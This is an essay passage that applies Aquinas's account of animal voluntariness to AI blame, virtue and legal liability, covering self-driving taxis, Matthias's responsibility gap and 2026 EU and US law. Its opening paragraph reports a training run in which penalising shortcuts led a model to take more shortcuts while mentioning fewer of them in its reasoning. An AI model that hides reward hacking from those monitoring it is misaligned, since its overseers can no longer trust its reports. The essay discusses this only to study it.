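Penalties can go wrong whatever kind of agent the model is. A dog that is beaten for growling may learn to bite without growling. Something similar happened in the small training run where Google's penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Signs of shortcuts became more common, and the model mentioned a smaller share of them. A trainer who is trying to fix a defect therefore has to check whether the dog still bites, while one who sees the penalty as punishment for guilt might be satisfied once the growling stops.

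Aquinas's treatment of the ox fits the withdrawal of a model quite well, although a company, unlike the owner of the ox, can keep a copy and release it again after repairs. A company that withdraws a harmful model prevents further harm, loses income and warns other developers, and none of this requires the model to be guilty. Calling the withdrawal a punishment of the model would imply that the model deserved it.

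Reproaching a chatbot, unlike cursing a fig tree, can have some effect, because the reproach becomes part of the text that the model responds to. If a user writes that the deleted file was the only copy, the model may look for a way to recover it and check more carefully before the next deletion. This effect usually ends with the conversation, unless the system stores a note or the developer later uses the exchange for training. The information about the file is the useful part of the reproach. Adding "you should be ashamed" is pointless unless the system can be ashamed, and an apology is poor evidence that it can, since its training text contains so many apologies.

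Even if some AI agents know their ends as ends, Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, doubts that we could hold them responsible. She uses three conditions from Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency*: the agent must face a choice between better and worse, be able to judge its options morally, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai grants that one could argue that a language model meets all three, but she questions the control condition for many kinds of harm, because a system can represent a complex moral judgment without being able to act on it.

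This is close to Aquinas's view that knowledge gives mastery only through the will. It applies most strongly to a model that only answers questions, since the reader decides what happens next. An agent with access to someone's files can delete a folder or leave it alone, so it has at least the means to act on its judgment. Whether it has control depends on whether judging the deletion to be wrong would stop it.

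Punishment would raise a further problem, because it has to take away something the offender wants. An agent that reasoned well but wanted nothing for itself might be at fault and still be impossible to punish. Aquinas, who never separates reason from will, would deny that such an agent could exist.

### Can an AI system be virtuous?

We praise people for their character as well as for particular acts. Tabaczek begins with a deliberately thin definition of virtue: a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power in a way that makes the agent better. He thinks an AI system could have virtues in this sense, and suggests we might call them "machine" virtues. A medical system that judged therapies well by combining a patient's history with predictions about treatments might have "machine prudence".

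He denies that AI could have virtue in the full sense. Human prudence requires at least an intuitive grasp of what human life is for. Moral virtues also perfect the appetites and involve the emotions, and Aquinas says their proper subject is the mind. Tabaczek discusses the philosopher Robert Audi's related distinction between acting *in accordance with* virtue and acting *from* it. Audi relies on Aristotle, who says that a just person must know that the act is just, choose it for its own sake, and do it from a firm and unchanging character. A well-trained model could come close to meeting the third condition without meeting the other two.

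The tame lion seems to meet Tabaczek's thin definition of virtue, although Aquinas denies that the lion strictly has any habits, let alone virtues. The requirement that virtue make the agent better is also hard to apply to AI on Tabaczek's own view. If a system is only an aggregate of parts, it has no nature of its own to perfect, and it gets better only as a knife does when somebody sharpens it.

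Thomists debated the subject in March 2026 at the Angelicum, the Dominican university in Rome. *Can AI be a tool for virtue* (Mares, 2026) reports that Jean Gové, a priest who coordinates a European AI research group within a Vatican department, read aloud from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" but declines to define those words. Gové objected that this leaves Claude with no definition of the good, no ranking of goods and no end for its good actions to serve, though he hoped the guidelines made it a safer tool.

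Alejandro Crosthwaite, a Dominican who teaches social sciences there, told the conference that virtue is right reason in an agent that determines itself, "not correct output". He added that a language model doesn't deliberate or have a will, because it only predicts the next piece of text from statistical patterns.

Crosthwaite is right about output, and Aristotle would agree with him. Crosthwaite's argument from prediction is weaker, because it describes what the model produces at each step, not how it arrives there. A model may have to plan a rhyme to predict the next word of a poem. Gové's complaint isn't decisive either, since parents bring up honest children without being able to define honesty. He could answer that such parents still have some idea of what honesty is for, and that Anthropic should be able to say what Claude's virtues are for.

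Several speakers were more worried about human virtue. Crosthwaite warned that people's prudence will weaken if AI takes over their judgments. Angela Knobel, a philosopher at the University of Dallas, said that moral and intellectual growth is uncomfortable and needs teachers and friends who push us. She compared AI to an opiate. These warnings would be just as serious if AI turned out to have no voluntariness at all.

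Calling a model "honest" can still help people know what to expect from it, much as calling a horse gentle does, without giving either any moral credit.

### What each placement implies

In the table, "above" means the agent has perfect voluntariness, including a will of its own. An agent that only reasons well would not qualify.

| Response | AI below the middle category | AI in the middle category | AI above the middle category |
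|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Approval of a product that works, as of a sharp knife | Admiration and encouragement, as for a guide dog, without moral credit | Moral credit for the act |
| Blame | A report of a defect | A reprimand for breaking a learned routine, without guilt | Guilt, if the agent could have judged and acted otherwise |
| Correction | Repair or redesign | Training that changes how things strike the agent | Reasons that the agent can examine and accept or reject, perhaps after an upbringing by training |
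| Withdrawal | Removal of a faulty product | Restraint of the agent and a warning to people, as with the ox | Possibly a deserved punishment, if the agent loses something it wants |

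## Who answers for the harm such an agent does?

An AI agent that lacks mastery over its acts cannot be guilty of the harm it does, but somebody else may be. A developer built the agent, a company runs it, and a user gave it a task. Perhaps none of them wanted or foresaw the harm. Aquinas discusses the voluntariness of animals in the same question of the *Summa* where he discusses how people can answer for what they failed to do or did unknowingly.

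### The helmsman and the archer

In article 3, Aquinas argues that something can be voluntary without any act. His example is a ship that sinks because the helmsman has stopped steering. Wind and rocks did the damage, but people attribute the loss to the helmsman. Aquinas adds that an omission counts as a cause only when the agent "can and ought to act". If the helmsman was unable to steer, or if nobody had entrusted the helm to him, the sinking is not his doing, even if steering would have saved the ship.

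A passenger who knows how to steer doesn't answer for a shipwreck she might have prevented, because steering isn't her job. Nor does a helmsman whom mutineers have tied to the mast, because he can't steer.

This reasoning does not depend on what the ship is like. A horse, unlike a ship, moves itself, but a rider who drops the reins is responsible for a trampled garden under the same two conditions. So for this purpose it matters little whether an AI agent has no voluntariness, like a stone, or imperfect voluntariness, like a dog. An agent with perfect voluntariness could share the guilt, as a dishonest clerk can share it with a manager who ignored what the clerk was doing.

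In article 8, Aquinas judges people who did not know what would happen by how they came to be ignorant. If they avoided finding out so that they would have an excuse, or didn't take the trouble to learn what they ought to know, their ignorance is voluntary and doesn't fully excuse them. But an archer who takes proper precautions, and still kills a passer-by he didn't know was on the road, kills involuntarily.

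### Foreseen and usual consequences

Aquinas later argues that foreseen consequences make an act better or worse (I-II q.20 a.5), because someone who foresees that many evils may follow and goes ahead anyway shows a more disordered will. He thinks unforeseen consequences also count if they follow from the nature of the act and in most cases, but not if they follow rarely and by accident.

Someone who lights a bonfire against a thatched barn therefore can't plead that he never thought about the thatch. But if the smoke wakes a bat and it flies into a cyclist's face, he can plead that he didn't foresee it. The rule about foreseen consequences is stricter than the rule about unforeseen ones, because it covers evils that only *may* follow. A person who knows about a small risk has foreseen it, even if the harm is rare.

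### Oxen, mules and tigers

An objector in the same article quotes the law of the goring ox from Exodus 21. If an ox kills someone, the people must stone it, but its owner goes free. If the ox had gored before and the owner had been warned but did not confine it, he must die too. The next verse lets him pay a ransom instead.

The chapter applies the same pattern to property. When one man's ox kills another's, the two men share the loss unless the owner knew that his ox gored and had not kept it in. Suppose that each ox was worth 100 and the carcass is worth 20. If the ox had no history of goring, the men sell the live ox and divide both the price and the carcass, so each ends up with 60 and has lost 40. If the owner knew and had not kept it in, he must replace the dead ox and may keep the carcass, so he loses 80 and his neighbour loses nothing.

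The objector argues that consequences seem to increase guilt, because the owner of an ox known to gore would not have been put to death if it had killed nobody. Aquinas replies that the killing follows from the nature of the cause, and that the law presumes the owner foresaw it. This explains why the killing counts against the owner, but not why a neighbour who left an equally dangerous ox loose escapes the penalty if it happens to kill nobody. Aquinas could say that the two men are equally guilty, and that a penalty can depend on more than guilt.

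Roman law separated payment from guilt more clearly. A rule dating back to the Twelve Tables, of about 450 BC, required the owner of a four-footed animal that did damage to pay for the damage or hand over the animal. The jurist Ulpian explained that the animal could do no wrong because it lacked reason. The rule covered harm caused by the animal's own wildness, such as a kick from a horse given to kicking. If a mule threw its load on someone because the driver had overloaded it, the victim had a claim for wrongful damage instead.

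Modern law often makes an animal's keeper pay for the harm it does without proof of negligence, a rule called *strict liability*. In England, under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however carefully he caged it. The keeper of a dog or a horse can be strictly liable too, but only if he knew of the characteristic that led to the harm. In 2003 the House of Lords applied this rule to horses that had panicked, broken out of their field and run into a car. Their keepers had to compensate the driver even though they had not been negligent.

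Aquinas would not have called the horses' keepers guilty, but he accepts that causing harm can have legal effects even without guilt. Church law barred some people who had caused a death from holy orders, and he says that this bar results from the act itself, whether or not the person was at fault.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn don't fit the usual ways of assigning responsibility, because people are responsible only for what they control. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to its operator through operating instructions that specify what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

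A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. He also thinks that society can't do without these machines, so it must find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

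But Matthias's own account gives a reason to think the gap is narrower. He says that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, and that its creator "must explicitly permit them". Someone who permits errors has foreseen them. Matthias would object that the creator knows only how often errors happen, and he dismisses such statistics because they can't guarantee that a particular machine will work. For Aquinas, however, it is enough to foresee that evils may follow.

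Suppose a taxi company expects its self-driving cars to have one serious collision per 10 million kilometres, and plans to run them for 100 million. It should expect about ten collisions. If these are independent, the chance of having none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The company can't predict which taxi will hit someone, or where, but it can be almost certain that some will.

This doesn't make the company guilty. If human drivers would have caused thirty collisions over the same distance, running the taxis may be the better choice. But the company still has to be able to defend that choice and the precautions it took. Matthias concedes in a note that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he calls this a different point. On Aquinas's principles it is the main point, because the manufacturer controlled whether to sell the lift,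 even if it didn't control how the lift later behaved.

Some accidents will still be nobody's fault, like the archer's. Matthias gives an example that involves no machine learning, in which a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a long radio delay. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. Learning machines may make blameless accidents more common. But Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the case of the panicking horses shows that a victim can receive legal compensation even when nobody is morally to blame.

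### The taxi at the crossing

Kirby and Danks (2024), in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, look for a different way to close the gap. In their example, an empty self-driving taxi has parked itself to reduce congestion. When someone hails it, it sets off and hits a pedestrian on a crossing.

Kirby and Danks borrow a distinction from Aquinas and other medieval theologians. Intellect narrows down the options, and will selects among what remains. On a rainy day, for example, intellect tells a person to take an umbrella, and will picks the red one over the blue. When a self-driving taxi has a collision at a crossing, its developers have supplied its "intellect" by choosing how it learns and responds. If they specified how it should behave at crossings, they are responsible for the collision. But if the crossing was painted in an unusual way, or the taxi had learned something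 its developers did not have in mind, Kirby and Danks say that its "will" selected an unexpected option, "and so the taxi is responsible".

Kirby and Danks are right that Aquinas thinks responsibility requires some openness. But he locates that openness in the agent's own deliberation, while they locate it in whatever the developers left unsettled. A trainer also leaves much of an animal's behaviour unsettled. A police horse that has learned to stay calm in crowds may bolt at a child's balloon, and nobody infers from the trainer's surprise that the horse could have examined its fear and stood still.

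If the taxi had every capacity Aquinas attributes to the horse, and apprehended pedestrians as things to avoid, its failure at the strange crossing would be a mistake in what it apprehended. To be responsible, it would also have to be able to question its judgment of the crossing and change it as a result. The developers didn't expect the collision, but that is a fact about their knowledge and doesn't show whether the taxi had this ability.

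The inference would also reward carelessness, because the less a developer tests a taxi, the more of its behaviour will be unexpected and the more of the blame would move to the taxi. On Aquinas's view of negligent ignorance, a developer who could and should have run the tests can't use surprise as an excuse.

Kirby and Danks might answer that they put "will" in quotation marks and say earlier in the essay that self-driving taxis almost certainly lack some of the capacities moral agents need, such as the ability to shape their own values. They also admit that they disagree with each other about what should follow if the taxi is responsible. Their distinction could still help an engineer find out whether a collision was caused by a rule somebody wrote or by something the taxi learned. But that is a question about causes, and either cause results from decisions that people made.

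### Developer, operator and passenger

Suppose an artist had painted the crossing as a bed of flowers, and the taxi did not recognise it as a crossing. Under Aquinas's rules, each person's responsibility depends on what that person knew and could do.

| | Answers for the collision if | Does not answer for it if |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its tests had shown that the taxi missed unusual crossings, or it skipped those tests to launch on time | It tested a wide range of crossings and had no reasonable way to find this failure |
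| Operator | It knew of near misses at painted crossings and kept sending taxis there | It had received no warning and had maintained the taxi properly |
| Passenger | He had covered one of the taxi's sensors on an earlier ride | He only hailed the taxi |

The operator who ignores near misses resembles the owner of the goring ox. Unlike oxen, though, all the taxis in a fleet may run the same trained model. If they do, one taxi's near miss is a warning about all of them, in every city, and the operator can't claim to have had no warning about a taxi just because that taxi has a clean record.

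Even if the taxi went on learning after the sale, as Matthias's lift did, the developer chose to allow this and could have limited what the taxi learned or checked the results. If the developer can also send new software to the taxi, it still partly controls it, whereas a carmaker in the 1970s could do little about a car it had sold except recall it.

The developer might also have tested properly and not known of the flaw, but been willing to release the taxi even if it had known. Aquinas describes a similar case, in which a man who wants to kill his enemy does so while believing he is shooting at a stag. The killing isn't voluntary, because he didn't know what he was doing, but it isn't involuntary either, because it doesn't go against his will. By the same reasoning, the developer would not have willed this collision, but couldn't claim that it happened against its will. Its readiness to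 release a dangerous taxi would be a fault whether or not anyone was hurt.

Some operators might employ a person to watch the taxis from a distance. If she watches twenty of them and has two seconds to notice that one is not slowing down, she has the helmsman's duty without his ability to steer. It would be unfair to blame her, though the company might benefit from doing so. The manager who designed her job could have given her fewer taxis or had them stop in unclear situations, so he is responsible for the omission.

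### Who gives the command?

Peirats and Arteaga (2026), in *Verdad, prudencia y mediación técnica*, use Aquinas's account of prudence to say which parts of a decision people can hand over. Prudence involves taking counsel about the means, judging the results, and commanding the act. They think AI can be very useful for counsel because it can survey far more information than a person can, but that command has to stay with a human being because it presupposes a choice by the will. Aquinas likewise denies that animals command.

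In their example, an AI system advises a charity to refuse help to a family because it estimates an 80% chance that the help will fail. The person in charge treats this as a warning. She then meets the family, learns that it has community support, and grants the help. Peirats and Arteaga see a legal version of the same idea in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and override them. They stress that having someone present is not enough, because an official who approves whatever the system proposes, perhaps for fear of contradicting the statistics, has given up the decision.

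This suits a charity, which has time to meet the family, but a self-driving taxi can't wait for a person to command each use of the brakes. Peirats and Arteaga say that handing command to an autonomous system leaves the moral act without a responsible subject, which resembles Matthias's gap. The helmsman example suggests a better conclusion, that the person who hands over command is still responsible. A helmsman who walks away from the helm answers for the sinking because he is responsible for walking away.

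Somebody also commanded the taxis to go out on these streets in this weather. Peirats and Arteaga could accept that as the human command, which would make their principle easier to apply to fast machines. People would have to decide what to delegate and remain able to stop it, but they would not have to approve every movement.

### Are robots too unlike animals?

Some researchers support the comparison with animals on practical grounds. Kate Darling, who studies human–robot interaction at MIT, told Freethink in *Meet MIT's Kate Darling* that a horse-drawn carriage was in some ways "the original semi-autonomous vehicle". In 2009, Schaerer and colleagues proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for negligent supervision, as the owner of a domesticated animal is.

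Deborah Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, agree that people should be liable for what robots do, but think comparing robots to animals is misleading. An owner trains an animal that nature supplied, whereas a manufacturer creates the whole robot, knows how its circuits work, and employs the people who write its instructions. Even a robot that learns depends on people to set it up and train it. They therefore think strict liability and negligence are relevant because robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability. They add that robots, unlike animals, can't suffer.

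The philosopher John Danaher replies in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that breeders have shaped domesticated animals too. He adds that robot makers work in teams and use hardware and software that others made, and that some of the software is opaque even to experts. He also doubts that knowing how something works makes a person responsible for what it does. Scientists have mapped the neural circuits of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and nobody holds them responsible for its behavior.

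Danaher's point about opacity applies especially to trained models, because nobody wrote their dispositions. But his worm example doesn't fully address Johnson and Verdicchio's point that manufacturers *make* robots as well as understand them. A scientist who designed a new worm and released it into a vineyard would be more responsible for the damage than one who only understood an existing worm.

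The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Owners could control their animals this way, but the law doesn't require it, and Danaher thinks this is mainly because it would be cruel. How much control we can demand of an owner therefore depends partly on what we owe to the thing he owns. If an AI system feels nothing, that objection doesn't apply to an off switch, and its operator has less excuse for not fitting one. If it turned out to feel something, as Aquinas's animals do, the duty to control it might have limits.

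Johnson and Verdicchio are still right that the law on animals is a poor guide to which person should pay. It usually holds the keeper liable, because the keeper lives with the animal and knows its habits. The person who uses an AI agent often knows much less about it than the developer, and can't repair it. The Roman option of handing over the animal would be useless too, since a copy of the program that caused an accident is worth very little to the victim. But the comparison does show that a machine's autonomy doesn't excuse the people behind it, since horses have always been autonomous to some extent and that has never been enough to excuse their owners.

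### Where the law stands at the end of 2026

European lawmakers have largely relied on product liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release, so Matthias's lift manufacturer couldn't escape liability merely by saying that the lift had changed. If technical complexity makes proof too difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

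Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. This excuse is narrower than the archer's, since he needs to show only that he himself took proper precautions. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and the directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

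The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue on the basis of fault, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, and reports renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with AI agents. One disputed question is who should answer for harm during testing, before a system is on sale. The product rules may not cover such harm, since they apply to products that have reached the market or entered service.

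In California, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves in a civil case by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. This is close to Aquinas's position. The taxi company can't blame the taxi, but it can try to show that nobody could have foreseen the flowers on the crossing. The law does not impose strict liability, so the pedestrian still has to establish a claim, for example under the state's general duty of ordinary care.

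The United States has no comparable federal law, though members of Congress have made several proposals. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October on Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It was still a discussion draft on 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two other bills on the most advanced models.

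The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An unintended action may be one the developer foresaw, such as an agent deleting files in a way that its tests had already revealed, or one that no test would have found. A developer liable for both would be in the position of the tiger's keeper. If liability covered only what the developer could have foreseen, its position would be closer to that of the man who knew that his ox gored.
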